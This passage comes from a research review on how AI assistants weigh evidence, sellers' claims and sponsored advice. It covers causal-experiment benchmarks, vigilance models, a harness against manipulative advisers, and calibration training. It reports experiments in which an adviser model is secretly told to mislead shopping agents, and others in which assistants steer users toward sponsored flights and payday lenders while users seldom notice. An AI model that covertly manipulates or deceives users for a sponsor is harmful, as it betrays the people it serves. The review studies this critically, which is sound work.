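Confounding caused more trouble when it reversed the apparent direction of an effect. In those systems, following the records means turning a control the wrong way, so the agent has to try the opposite direction. Opus's fix rate on these systems was about half its rate on the surrogate problem.

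### Where the investigations stop

The simulator can grade every setting an agent tries, so Chen and colleagues could see how far each investigation got. They counted a lever as tested only if the agent changed nothing else at the same time, since otherwise the agent could not tell what had caused the result. These figures come from each model's first run.

| Step reached | GPT-6 Astra | Claude Opus 5.5 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | All 12 models |
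|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tested a true lever on its own | 94% | 59% | 57% | 55% |
| Tested it in the helpful direction | 89% | 44% | 54% | 49% |
| Tried a fix that works | 50% | 39% | 6% | 20% |
| Recommended a fix that works | 50% | 39% | 2% | 20% |
| Also explained the cause correctly | 41% | 17% | 2% | 11% |

Most of Opus's investigations failed early because it either never isolated the right control or changed it only in the wrong direction. Astra nearly always found a relevant control but often missed the right setting or a second control that the fix needed. Gemini chose what to test about as well as Opus but hardly ever found a setting that worked.

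Once an agent had tried a working fix, it recommended that fix 95% of the time. By contrast, the shopping agents that marked evidence as missing bought anyway, and the models that detected spin still rated the treatment highly. The difference is probably because an agent can act on the result of an experiment on 400 fresh units without discounting it, and so rarely faces the harder step of deciding how much to trust a flawed result.

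Only 55% of the working fixes came with a correct explanation. An assistant can therefore give good advice with a wrong explanation, and a user who relies on that explanation for the next purchase may choose badly.

Some failures came from poor record-keeping. On each turn, the agent normally receives only its latest result and its own notes. When Chen and colleagues gave it the full conversation, Astra's acceptance rate rose from 41% to 56%, while GPT-6.1 Sol's did not change. Doubling the number of experiments raised Opus's acceptance rate from 17% to 30%.

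A simple script provides a baseline for interpreting the fix rates. It ranks the controls by their correlation with the outcome, tests the top three in both directions and then adjusts the dose. It fixed 51% of the 54 systems, compared with 53% for Astra, and 53% of the full set of 540, compared with 37% for Opus. Correlation was good enough for choosing which controls to test because the script then checked them by experiment. The script could not explain the causes well, and on the full set it never fixed a system with two separate causes or opposite effects in two subgroups.

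### Reasoning or recall

*Unveiling Causal Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2025) argues that language models only repeat causal facts from their training text. Its first argument is that models learn by predicting the next word, and the order of words in a sentence is not the order of causes and effects. It also reports that four models from 2024 or earlier did worse on questions drawn from news published after the models were trained than on older tests.

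Neither argument is conclusive. People also read and write words in order, and how a model learns does not determine what it learns. Claude 3 Opus scored below 70% on the hard version of the news questions, but that version also included misleading causes, so its questions were trickier as well as newer.

Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *METER*, kept only causes and effects that three strong models did not connect without the accompanying passage, to remove questions that models could answer from memory. With the passage, GPT-5 identified 93% of the causes, correctly predicted the result of a new action 82% of the time, and correctly judged how events might have gone differently 72% of the time. Guessing would score 20%. Models can evidently learn unfamiliar causal relationships from a passage.

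However, METER's passages state or imply the causes, so a model can identify a cause correctly by accepting the writer's account. A model could score 93% on this part of METER and still accept a seller's causal claims without checking the evidence.

ACED is better evidence of general ability because it assigns roles at random, so remembered facts don't help an agent find the lever. A script that chose controls and doses at random fixed 13% of the systems, far fewer than Astra did, but enough to show that an agent can fix a system without much causal understanding. The acceptance rate is more informative because an agent must also separate causes from decoys to be accepted. Astra did both in 43% of attempts.

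Roy and Parbhoo offer a proof that neither prompting nor ordinary fine-tuning can ever teach a model to distinguish causal graphs that produce nearly identical data. But their main example treats a chain and a fork as needing opposite answers, when the two imply the same correlations and so must get the same answer under the Corr2Cause rule. The 0.84 that o3-mini reached through prompts alone is also hard to reconcile with such a limit. The view that models only recite looks wrong for the best current models. There is much more support for the view that their reasoning is unreliable, especially when nobody has told them which comparison to make.

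### From experiments to a seller's dossier

An ACED agent that distrusts its records can run an experiment, which a buyer's assistant usually cannot do. In the systems whose records left out some units, the agent could avoid the problem by testing a fresh batch. Someone looking at the Prevagen chart, which was missing day 60, could not run a new test.

ACED also has no seller who might run thirty analyses and show the agent only the best one, although its data can be confounded or incomplete. The benchmark therefore does not test whether a model can infer anything from what a seller leaves out, or how much it would reduce a claimed effect to account for selective reporting. ACED also deliberately makes real background knowledge useless, but that knowledge is often a buyer's best resource, as it was with Prevagen.

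Deciding what evidence to get next is the ability most likely to carry over. An agent that can email a company, search a trial register or propose a pilot in half the offices can make only a limited number of useful requests, much like the limit of 15 experiments. Judging by the results, it may also help to ask an assistant a specific question, such as whether users and non-users were alike beforehand, instead of whether the product is any good.

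When a failure had two separate causes, agents often found one, fixed it and stopped. This may matter here too, because an assistant with the same habit could notice that a sleep trial was small, lower its confidence a little, and never look for the four unpublished trials.

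## How sellers and sponsors sway assistants

The records in ACED could mislead an agent, but nobody arranged them to do so. A seller, by contrast, chooses what the assistant reads and gains if the assistant accepts it. Psychologists use "vigilance" to mean adjusting trust in a message to the sender's motives and incentives. Without enough vigilance, an assistant buys whatever a persuasive page recommends, but too much makes it reject good advice.

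### A formula for advice from someone with something to gain

Suppose someone recommends a credit card and earns a bonus if you sign up. *Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* sets out how far an ideal listener should believe them. The speaker cares about a mixture of two rewards:

joint reward = λ × listener's reward + (1 − λ) × speaker's reward

Here λ (lambda) measures goodwill, from 0 for a purely selfish speaker to 1 for a purely altruistic one. The speaker tends to say whatever would bring the highest joint reward if a trusting listener acted on it:

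probability of a recommendation ∝ exp(β × expected joint reward)

A higher β (beta) means the speaker picks the most rewarding recommendation more consistently. The listener then uses Bayes' rule to infer the card's quality from the recommendation, comparing how likely the speaker would be to make it if the card were good and if it were bad.

The numbers below are invented. The speaker must recommend one of two cards, which are equally likely to be the better one. The better card is worth 1 to the listener and the other is worth 0. Any bonus is worth 1 to the speaker. β is 5, and λ is 0.3 for a stranger and 0.8 for a friend.

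| Who recommends the card | Chance of recommending it if it is better | Chance if it is worse | Bayes factor | Belief that it is better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stranger, no bonus | 82% | 18% | 4.5 | 82% |
| Stranger, with bonus | 99% | 88% | 1.1 | 53% |
| Friend, no bonus | 98% | 2% | 55 | 98% |
| Friend, with bonus | 99% | 5% | 21 | 95% |

The bonus makes the stranger's advice almost worthless, because a stranger would probably recommend the card whether or not it was good, but it weakens the friend's advice only a little.

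People reason much like this. In an experiment with 626 US adults, the speaker was a stranger, neighbour, close friend or partner, and the bonus ranged from nothing to $1,000. In three scenarios, average judgements correlated with the formula's predictions at 0.94 to 0.99 (1 would be a perfect match). A cruder rule, goodwill minus incentive, predicted the judgements about as well.

A second experiment, with 555 people, tested the formula against the cruder rule. This time the speaker gained when the listener did. In the credit card case, for example, they split the bonus. Larger incentives made people trust the advice more, as the formula predicts and the cruder rule does not. A seller's gain is therefore a reason for doubt only to the extent that the seller gains whether or not the buyer does. A software company that gets paid only if pupils' scores rise has much the same interest as the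 principal, provided it has no influence over the test.

### Vignettes and YouTube adverts

Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Sensitive to the Motives Behind Communication?*, gave similar scenarios to ten models, most of them from 2024. They asked each model how trustworthy each speaker was, how much the speaker stood to gain, and how good the recommended option was. They put the first two answers into the formula and checked whether its predictions matched the third. The test therefore measures whether a model's judgment of the option is consistent with its answers about the speaker, not whether those answers are right.

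The four larger models that answered without extended reasoning had correlations of 0.79 to 0.91, while three small models had correlations of 0.29 to 0.61. Reasoning models also did worse than the four larger models, with o1 and o3-mini at about 0.7 and DeepSeek-R1 at 0.33. DeepSeek-R1's correlation was 0.79 when someone made a recommendation to it directly, but −0.14 when it was helping a user who had received one, which is the usual position of an assistant.

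Wu and colleagues then took 300 sponsored segments from YouTube videos, removed the brand names, and asked three of the models the same questions. They tried four versions of the prompt on each model, and every correlation was below 0.2, with several close to zero. Adding one sentence that told the model to consider the channel's intentions and incentives raised all twelve correlations, eight of them significantly, but the highest was only 0.31. Even with the reminder, the models did worse on long adverts. In one set-up, GPT-4o's correlation was 0.39 for the shortest quarter of the transcripts and zero for the longest quarter.

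The fall in correlation from about 0.9 to below 0.2 probably exaggerates the models' loss of vigilance. In the vignettes, the speakers ranged from strangers to partners and the bonuses from $0 to $1,000. Trust and incentives varied less among the YouTube channels, which all had sponsors, and a narrower range lowers a correlation even if the reasoning stays the same. A real advert also describes the product, and the formula ignores this legitimate basis for rating it. Nobody checked how good the products were, so a low correlation does not show that the models believed the adverts. The effect of length is harder to explain away, and a vendor's dossier is usually longer than a YouTube advert.

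### Bad advice to newer shopping agents

*Under the Influence* (Robinson, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2026) tested six newer models, including Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Terra and Gemini 3.6 Flash, on tasks where the right choice was known. In each of ten shopping tasks, the agent saw four listings for the same sort of item, such as a car, a phone or a flat to rent, and had to buy the best deal. The listings came from Facebook Marketplace and Kijiji, and one of the four was a scam that the site had later removed. Other tasks involved downloading a file safely and choosing code to repair a program.

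In some runs, GPT-5 advised the agent. It knew the right answer and had been secretly told either to help the agent or to mislead it. Without an adviser, the agents bought the best deal 68% of the time on average. Helpful advice raised this to 92%, and harmful advice cut it to 22%, slightly worse than picking a listing at random. With harmful advice, GPT-5.6 Terra's rate fell from 67% to 10%.

The agents could often recognise bad advice. When Robinson and colleagues asked them to rate the advised purchase from −1 (completely against the goal) to 1 (ideal), harmful suggestions averaged −0.48 and helpful ones 0.65. But, as in the test of spin, the agents could still fail to act on a problem they had recognised.

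Robinson and colleagues conclude that the models trust others naively. Part of that trust may be reasonable, because the agent's instructions described an outside adviser who would make suggestions, with no hint that the adviser might lie. Telling the agent that the advice could be helpful or manipulative raised its success under harmful advice by 25 points, to 47%, still well below its score without an adviser.

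### A harness that keeps the sales talk out

Robinson and colleagues also built a "vigilance harness", a program that wraps around the model and makes the final choice. It asks the model three questions in separate conversations:

- What is the adviser telling the agent to do?
- How good would that action be, from −1 to 1? (The model sees the action but not the adviser's arguments for it.)
- What would the agent do with no advice?

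The harness keeps a running estimate of the adviser's usefulness, again called λ, which starts at 0.5. If v is the model's rating of the advised action, the harness treats (1 + v) ÷ 2 as the probability of such a rating from a good adviser, and the remainder as its probability from a bad one. Bayes' rule then gives an updated estimate, and λ moves part of the way towards it:

new λ = old λ + 0.5 × |v| × (updated estimate − old λ)

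When the adviser and the agent disagree, the harness follows the adviser only if λ is greater than τ (tau), the agent's success rate without advice.

For a single purchase, the equations reduce to a new λ of 0.5 + 0.25v² for a positive rating and 0.5 − 0.25v² for a negative one. An agent that succeeds 68% of the time will therefore take advice only if v is above about 0.85. The average rating of good advice was 0.65, which gives a λ of 0.61, so the harness is cautious enough that it would reject typical good advice along with the bad.

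The shopping results fit this arithmetic.

| Set-up | Best deal bought, harmful advice | Best deal bought, helpful advice |
|---|---|---|
| No adviser | 68% | 68% |
| Adviser, no protection | 22% | 92% |
| Harness, τ set to the agent's own success rate | 67% | 72% |
| Harness, τ = 0.2 | 0% | 100% |
| Harness, τ = 0.5 | 58% | 93% |
| Harness, τ = 0.8 | 67% | 70% |

After one purchase, λ always lies between 0.25 and 0.75, so the harness follows every adviser when τ is 0.2 and none when τ is 0.8. The recommended setting removes nearly all the harm, but an agent that ignored its adviser would have done almost as well. When τ is 0.5, the harness follows any advice that the model scores above zero. If helpful and harmful advice were equally common, this setting would succeed 76% of the time, compared with 69% for the recommended one. But it did much worse on the download task, and it looks best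 for shopping only in hindsight and on ten tasks, so it needs a new test.

The most useful part of the design for a buyer's assistant may be the separation of extraction from appraisal. One model could extract the claim and the data from a brochure, and another could appraise them without seeing the slogans. This would not help with trials or results that the seller left out.

### Position, badges and wording

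A seller can also influence an agent without advising it. In a mock shop built by Allouah and colleagues, a "Sponsored" tag slightly lowered a product's chances of being chosen. The researchers also varied several other features at random and tested three 2025 models. Each page displayed eight products in two rows of four. The table shows how these features affect a product that the agent would otherwise choose 10% of the time.

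| Change to the listing | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Overall Pick" tag | 24.3% | 19.9% | 42.6% |
| Average rating 0.1 stars higher | 15.4% | 20.3% | 16.0% |

Position also affected the models' choices. Moving a product from the bottom right corner to the middle of the top row made Claude Sonnet 4 about five times as likely to choose it. GPT-4.1 preferred the first column and Gemini 2.5 Flash the third and fourth. These differences cannot be explained by the fact that real shops may place good products near the top of the page. Telling the models to ignore position made little difference, and the bias persisted when they received a plain text list instead of a web page.

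The "Overall Pick" badge is a less clear-cut case. In the experiment, it carried no information because a computer assigned it at random. In a real shop, it might reflect sales or returns, and an agent would then be right to give it some weight. Before relying on the badge, an agent should find out how the shop awards it and whether the shop earns more from the products it endorses.

The most direct way for sellers to sway a shopping agent is through their product descriptions. Allouah and colleagues had another model rewrite one product's description to appeal to the agent, without inventing features. The product's share of purchases rose by 2.7 to 5.6 percentage points on average, depending on the agent. Three-quarters of the rewrites had no significant effect, but the largest gain was 23.6 points, for a phone cover. These results came from a single attempt at each rewrite, and a seller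 could test hundreds of versions.

An earlier study suggests that such rewrites might exploit models' preference for text that states its relevance to the question. Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, gave older models such as LLaMA-2 and GPT-4 a disputed question and two real web passages with opposite answers, and recorded which passage the model sided with. Adding a line at the top that said the text was about the question made the model substantially more likely to side with that passage. Adding scientific references or making the tone more neutral had little effect or a slightly negative one.

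Wan and colleagues take this as a sign that models judge evidence differently from people. Ignoring references is not always a mistake, since anyone can add a citation, and adding one does not improve the study described. But responding to a line that only states the topic is hard to defend. A seller whose page opens with "Does this sleep aid work?" might gain an advantage over an independent review that never uses that wording. Nobody seems to have repeated this experiment on the latest models.

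### When the operator favours a sponsor

Influence can also come from an assistant's operator, the company that deploys it and writes its standing instructions, if that company has a deal with a seller. Checking sources carefully does not help much here, because the conflict of interest is in the instructions that the model is supposed to follow.

In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 23 models to act as assistants on a flight-booking site that had sponsorship deals with some airlines. Each model had to choose between a sponsored flight and one with a similar schedule at about half the price. Eighteen models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time. The rate was 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast and 28% for Claude Opus 4.5.

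In *Just Ask for a Table*, Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on ten models that anyone can download and two older OpenAI models. They found average rates of 47% and 53%. They also tried four short additions that a user could make to the request.

| What the user adds | Sponsored flight recommended, ten downloadable models | Two OpenAI models |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 46.9% | 53.0% |
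| Act as my independent adviser | 20.1% | 16.5% |
| Disregard instructions to favour sponsors | 3.7% | 1.5% |
| Pick the cheapest flight with an acceptable schedule | 2.4% | 6.5% |
| List every flight in a neutral table, then pick the cheapest acceptable one | 1.0% | 0.0% |

The paper's title attributes the effect to the table, but the last request also tells the model to pick the cheapest flight, and that instruction alone accounts for most of the effect. Flights on similar schedules are easy to rank by price. A principal choosing maths software has no such rule, and a table of the vendors' claimed gains would present a confounded comparison and a randomised trial as if they were equivalent. A table with columns for study design, comparison group and missing results might do better, though nobody has tested one against a sponsor's instructions.

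Some users will not think to add such a request. Maier and colleagues also instructed the models to promote payday lenders, which offer small loans at very high interest, and had them answer people in financial distress. The two OpenAI models promoted a lender in all 200 trials, and the other models did so in 958 of 1,000.

Users are also unlikely to notice the steering. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, had 2,012 people choose an e-book to keep, with a random fifth of the catalogue secretly sponsored. People chose a sponsored book 22% of the time with a search engine that ranked those books higher, and 61% with a chatbot instructed to promote them. Only 22% of the chatbot's users reported noticing any bias. With a warning and "Sponsored" labels, the chatbot's rate was still 55%, and the difference could be due to chance. Chatbot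 users were about as willing as search users to keep their book instead of taking a dollar, so the chatbot did not obviously leave them with books they disliked. However, choosing a book for pleasure has lower stakes than choosing a drug or a loan.

These experiments show how models behave under such instructions, but they don't show what companies currently tell them. *Generative AI Advertising as a Problem of Trustworthy Commercial Intervention* (Qiu and Mei, 2026) reviewed the main assistants' published policies in May 2026. ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot put labelled adverts below the answer, and Anthropic had promised to keep Claude free of adverts.

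Adverts can reach an agent through the outside tools it calls. Pouryousef, Montazer and colleagues (2026), in *Ads for Agents*, checked about 101,000 openly accessible tool servers in November and found signs of advertising on only 0.57%. But just 9% of the adverts they collected had an explicit sponsored label, and 65% of the links hid their destination. An agent that was suspicious only of adverts labelled as sponsored would therefore miss most of them.

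### Whether motive still counts after the design is graded

If an assistant grades a company's trial with RoB 2 and finds a low risk of bias, should it discount the result further because the company paid for the trial?

The best evidence for a further discount is the 2017 Cochrane review *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, by Lundh and colleagues. It combined 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices with other studies. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to report favourable results (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach favourable conclusions (1.19 to 1.51). Yet they were no worse on randomisation, concealed assignment, follow-up or selective reporting of outcomes, and were better at keeping participants and researchers unaware of who got which treatment. Lundh and colleagues conclude that sponsorship causes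 a bias that the standard tools do not detect. Lisa Bero, the review's senior author, had argued in Medical Xpress (2012) that reviewers should count sponsorship as a risk of bias in its own right.

However, the ratio of 1.27 may arise because companies make useless products look good, or because they mostly pay for large trials of products that already seem to work. These two explanations call for opposite responses. Suppose that half of all products work, and that an independent trial has a 90% chance of a favourable result if the product works and 30% if it doesn't. Then 60% of independent trials are favourable, compared with about 76% (60% × 1.27) of sponsored ones.

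| What explains the extra favourable results | Share of products that work | Chance of a favourable result if the product is useless | Belief after a favourable result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent trial, for comparison | 50% | 30% | 75% |
| Sponsors make useless products look good | 50% | 62% | 59% |
| Sponsors test better products | 77% | 30% | 91% |

The review's main figure doesn't show which explanation is right, and the truth could be a mixture. One way to separate them is to compare studies of the same product. *Relationship between Research Outcomes and Risk of Bias, Study Sponsorship* did this for reviews of artificially sweetened drinks and body weight. Three of the four reviews funded by sweetener companies had favourable results, compared with one of the 23 reviews they did not fund. The risk of bias was similar in both groups. Better products cannot explain the gap, because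 all the reviews concerned the same kind of drink. But four reviews is a tiny sample, and the confidence interval for the ratio of the two proportions runs from 2 to 127.

Some of the bias therefore seems to be real, and the routes it could take are mostly known. *Industry funding biases drug trial studies in favor of sponsors' products* (Medical Xpress, 2017) quotes the Cochrane reviewers, who list the framing of the question, the design, the conduct of the study, the analysis, selective reporting and spin. RoB 2 does not cover unfair comparisons or unpublished trials, though a full GRADE assessment does. Grading a study's design can therefore leave much of the sponsor's possible influence unchecked, and the Cochrane finding concerns that narrower check.

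The objection to a blanket discount is that it rejects sound trials because of who paid for them. Marking down every sponsored study would have penalised both Khan Academy's randomised trials and the better-blinded trials in the Cochrane review. GRADE already treats company funding as a reason to suspect missing trials, so an assistant that lowered its rating for that and then again for motive would count one flaw twice. And if a company could not reduce the discount by producing better evidence, it would have little reason to pay for a proper trial.

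The credit-card formula suggests how to reconcile the two positions. A speaker gives up nothing by making a bare recommendation, so its value depends mostly on the speaker's motive. A company that runs a registered trial cannot choose the result in the same way. Its motive can affect the evidence only through the choices it controls, such as the comparison, the outcome measured, the analysis and which trials to publish. An assistant can try to check each of these choices.

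When a seller has an interest in a claim, the assistant should check the evidence more thoroughly and give it less weight if questions remain. There is little reason to reduce that weight further if all the company's trials are public, the comparison is one the buyer would have chosen, and the results match a plan written in advance. If the assistant cannot find the plan, it should reduce the weight according to how much the company could have gained by departing from it. The assistant should also draw its own conclusion from the results, because the Cochrane review found that conclusions agreed with results less often in sponsored studies than in other studies.

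An assistant that finds a trial's analysis plan still has to read it and compare it with the report. *Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* found that results favoured the sponsor in 89% of company-sponsored trials with an available analysis plan and in 88% of those without one. These figures give no sign that publishing a plan makes a favourable result less likely, although heavily cited trials are unusual and many of these treatments probably did work.

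A small discount may remain even then, because nobody outside the company can check how staff handled every patient or data file. The Cochrane figures can't be used to set its size. In the invented example, an assistant that has checked nothing and blames the sponsor for every extra favourable result lowers its belief from 75% to 59%. A sponsored trial that passes the checks should be discounted much less than that.

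## Training a model to weigh evidence: the Ibis0 experiment and other methods

Reminder prompts and the vigilance harness leave the model unchanged. Training could improve how the model responds to evidence, but it requires thousands of cases, a correct answer for each, and a rule for scoring the model's answers. Researchers have trained models this way on biology experiments, causal puzzles and medical exam questions. None of the projects below used vendors' claims or advertising, so their results are evidence about training methods, not about how well a finished buyer's assistant would work.

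### Predicting one experiment from others

The closest experiment dates from October 2026. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, built a benchmark called EDB-Bio and used it to train a group of models called Ibis0. Each case gives a biological hypothesis and up to 16 results from other experiments. The model must state the probability that one further experiment, whose result it cannot see, supports the hypothesis. There are 96,000 hypotheses for training and 6,000 for the main test, divided equally among three fields:

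- drug effects: whether a drug raises or lowers a gene's activity in a given line of cancer cells;
- gene dependency: whether a given line of cancer cells needs a particular gene to grow;
- genetic variants: whether a variant goes with a human trait in a stated direction.

In one case, the hypothesis is that the cancer drug encorafenib raises the activity of a gene in a line of stomach cancer cells. Two of the six results show the drug lowering the gene's activity in lung cells and raising it by a similar amount in skin cells. A third shows no effect of a different drug in the stomach cells, and the other three are irrelevant. The hidden experiment supported the hypothesis, but the six results were not enough to be confident of that.

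Igoe and colleagues deliberately included irrelevant results, which make up over a third of the evidence in the drug field. They also varied how much conclusive evidence each case contained, so that a good model would be confident in some cases and uncertain in others. During training, the model saw between 2 and 16 results at once and stated one probability. In a separate test on 768 cases, the researchers revealed the results one at a time and recorded the model's probability after each, to see how much each result changed it.

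A hypothesis counts as supported only if the hidden experiment passes a statistical threshold in the predicted direction. Most of the unsupported hypotheses had inconclusive results, not contrary ones. The models therefore learn to predict whether an experiment will support a hypothesis, which is slightly different from whether the hypothesis is true.

### Why the reward favours honest probabilities

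The reward for a stated probability p is:

reward = 1 − (p − θ)²

Here θ (theta) is 1 if the hidden experiment supported the hypothesis and 0 if it did not. Suppose that, given the evidence, the true chance of support is q. The average reward is then:

q × [1 − (1 − p)²] + (1 − q) × [1 − p²] = 1 − q(1 − q) − (p − q)²

Only the last term contains p, and its penalty is zero only when p = q, so the model scores highest by stating the true chance. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "strictly proper".

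If the true chance is 70%, a model that outputs 70% gets an average reward of 0.79, compared with 0.70 for outputting 100% and 0.75 for outputting 50%. The error must be squared because a reward of 1 minus the unsquared error would average 0.58 for outputting 70% and 0.70 for outputting 100%, so training would make the model overconfident.

Igoe and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train two versions of Qwen3-30B-A3B, a model that anyone can download. In this method, the model answers each question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. One version gives its probability immediately, and the other reasons in writing first. A third version, the classifier, outputs a single number instead of text. They trained it with a different strictly proper scoring rule, cross-entropy, which penalizes confident mistakes more heavily.

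### What the training improved

A forecaster needs both calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely its stated probabilities match how often the claims turn out to be true. Discrimination is how well it ranks true claims above false ones, whatever the exact probabilities. A model that assigns 50% to every claim is perfectly calibrated if half the claims are true, but it has no discrimination.

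The Brier score is the average of (p − θ)². It reflects both, and lower is better. In the table, calibration error is roughly the average gap between the stated probabilities and the share of hypotheses that experiments supported. AUROC measures discrimination, and guessing scores 50. The last column gives the Brier score after a simple correction that shifts and stretches each model's probabilities to fit known answers in the same field.

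| Model | Brier score | Calibration error | AUROC | Brier score after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.250 | 0 | 50 | – |
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.334 | 0.310 | 66.1 | 0.232 |
| Qwen3, reasoning | 0.297 | 0.270 | 70.4 | 0.215 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.288 | 0.260 | 73.7 | 0.206 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.277 | 0.239 | 75.2 | 0.200 |
| Ibis0, reasoning | 0.207 | 0.033 | 73.3 | 0.206 |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.193 | 0.032 | 77.3 | 0.192 |
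| Ibis0 classifier | 0.177 | 0.066 | 82.0 | 0.171 |

The two frontier models, which the researchers tested in July 2026, did somewhat worse than a constant forecast of 50%, although Claude Opus 5 beat that forecast on genetic variants. All three Ibis0 models beat it in every field.

The frontier models' poor scores may be due more to the test's 50% base rate than to how the models weigh evidence. Igoe and colleagues chose the hypotheses so that experiments supported half of them, but only 9% to 10% of measurements in the original drug and gene-dependency data pass the threshold. A model that knew that lower rate would sensibly start with a low probability, and the frontier models' probabilities were too low. Telling them to start from 50% modestly improved their calibration but worsened their discrimination.

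The correction in the last column supports the same conclusion. It removes most of the frontier models' disadvantage and puts Claude Opus 5 slightly ahead of the Ibis0 version that reasons. Only the classifier keeps a large lead. But the correction requires known answers to similar claims, which a buyer rarely has.

Only part of the classifier's lead comes from weighing evidence. On genetic variants, it gave the right answer an average probability of 73% before it saw any results, and the evidence added only 5 percentage points. On gene dependency, it started near 50% and gained 18 points. It also trained on far more cases than the other models. The researchers saved copies of each model during training and kept the best one. The published settings imply that the classifier they kept had trained on about 300,000 cases, counting repeats, compared with roughly 17,000 for the version without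 reasoning and 10,000 for the version with it. The result is therefore weak evidence that reasoning does not help.

### Overreaction to each new result

A model can make good final forecasts and still react badly to individual pieces of evidence. Igoe and colleagues compared each change in a model's stated odds with the change that the outcomes justified, on a logarithmic scale. A ratio of 1 means the changes were the right size, and a lower ratio means the model overreacted. The last column of the table applies each ratio to an invented result that should double the odds and so raise a 20% belief to 33%.

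| Model | Justified change ÷ actual change | Belief after the result |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, no reasoning | 0.13 | 98% |
| Ibis0 classifier | 0.41 | 58% |
| Ibis0, no reasoning | 0.89 | 35% |

The frontier models fell between the first and last rows. For models that write their probabilities as text, the ratios exaggerate the problem somewhat, because random variation between answers looks like overreaction. The calculation also leaves out results that did not change the stated probability, and for Ibis0 without reasoning these were 68% of all results. Many of them were irrelevant, so ignoring them may have been correct.

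The classifier also gave early results more weight than the other Ibis0 models did, which a seller could exploit by opening with the best trial. When it was given one supporting and one opposing result together, their joint effect differed from the sum of their separate effects by a factor of about 2.6 in the odds, compared with less than 1.3 for the two versions trained by reinforcement learning. An assistant that reads a dossier in pieces might therefore do better with one of those two versions, even though the classifier had a better overall score.

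### Choosing what to look at next

An assistant also has to decide which missing document to ask a seller for. Igoe and colleagues tested a similar choice by hiding all 16 results and letting a model pick which to reveal first. A separate program used the Ibis0 classifier to estimate how much each result would reduce the classifier's uncertainty, then picked the one that would reduce it most. Its first pick yielded about 2.5 times as much information as that of the best frontier model asked to choose directly.

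The measure of information gained favours the program, because the same classifier guided its choices and scored them. When measured by the probability given to the right answer, the program only slightly outperformed Claude Opus 5. Ibis0 without reasoning did no better than the other models when it had to choose questions directly, so training it to state good probabilities had not taught it this skill.

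### Calibration carried over, discrimination did not

A buyer's assistant will meet products unlike any in its training, so transfer to a new field matters more than the headline scores. Igoe and colleagues trained the classifier on two fields and tested it on the third. The Brier score splits approximately into three parts:

Brier score = miscalibration − discrimination + 0.25

The 0.25 comes from the even split between supported and unsupported hypotheses. The last two columns show how much of the improvement from full training remained when the classifier was trained without data from that field.

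| Field left out | Brier score, untrained | Trained on the other two fields | Trained on all three | Calibration gain kept | Discrimination gain kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug effects | 0.363 | 0.254 | 0.206 | 86% | 10% |
| Gene dependency | 0.286 | 0.234 | 0.171 | 64% | 0% |
| Genetic variants | 0.351 | 0.299 | 0.154 | 58% | −7% |

The classifier had learned to avoid unjustified extreme probabilities, but in a new field it was hardly better than the untrained model at telling good hypotheses from bad ones. In two of the three fields, it still did no better than a constant forecast of 50%. Training an assistant on medical evidence might therefore make it more cautious about software claims without making it much better at judging them.

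Even the calibration result may not extend to sellers' claims. Igoe and colleagues point out that all three fields had the same even split of true and false claims, which may explain why calibration carried over. A classifier that had only learned to stay near 50% would have looked better calibrated in all of them. Suppose an assistant trained this way assesses a product in a market where only 10% of products work, and the evidence for it has a Bayes factor of 4. Starting from 50%, the assistant would put the chance that the product works at 80%, but only 31% of products with such evidence would work. A trainer could reduce this risk by varying the share of true claims between batches and telling the model the share for each batch.

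The transfer test covered only the classifier, so the versions whose reactions were closer to the right size might do better. All the Ibis0 models read neat summaries, and no seller had chosen which results to include. Igoe and colleagues suggest that the same approach could test how models respond to weak methods, missing details and conflicts of interest, but they have not yet tried it.

### Fine-tuning on causal questions

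A trainer could instead teach causal reasoning directly. In 2023, Jin and colleagues fine-tuned small language models to give the correct answers to about 206,000 Corr2Cause puzzles. The best model's F1 score reached 0.95, but it fell to 0.55 when the researchers reworded the questions and to 0.68 when they only replaced the letters A, B and C with Z, Y and X. On questions about confounders, changing the letters cut the score from 0.99 to 0.70. Renaming variables doesn't change which ones are confounders, so the drop suggests that the model had not learned to reason about confounding.

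The answer key can also reward a model for rejecting every causal claim. Roy and Parbhoo built 18,000 larger puzzles in which the correct answer is always "no", so a model that always answered "no" would score 100%. Training an assistant only on flawed sales evidence would teach it to do the same.

*CausalFlip* (Wang, Zhu and Li, 2026) uses questions designed to defeat models that match words. The questions come in pairs that involve the same events but have opposite answers. For example, one question asks whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon season (no), and the other asks whether the monsoon season causes both (yes). One question goes into training and the other into the test, so a model that repeats the answer it learned for those events will be wrong.

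The researchers compared four ways of preparing Llama-3.2-3B, a small model. In the confounder set, the pattern to recognise is one event causing two others. In the chain set, it is one event causing a second, which causes a third. In the collider set, it is two separate events causing a third.

| Training | Confounder | Chain | Collider |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 61% | 63% |
| Correct answers only | 52% | 64% | 66% |
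| Correct answers and written reasoning | 89% | 69% | 86% |
| The same, with the reasoning gradually dropped from the training target | 90% | 76% | 85% |

Training on answers alone had almost no effect. Adding the reasoning helped a lot, but part of that gain may come from memorization. For example, the reasoning for the umbrella question states that umbrella sales do not lead to traffic jams and that the season links the two, which largely answers the other question in the pair. A stricter test would use events the model had never seen.

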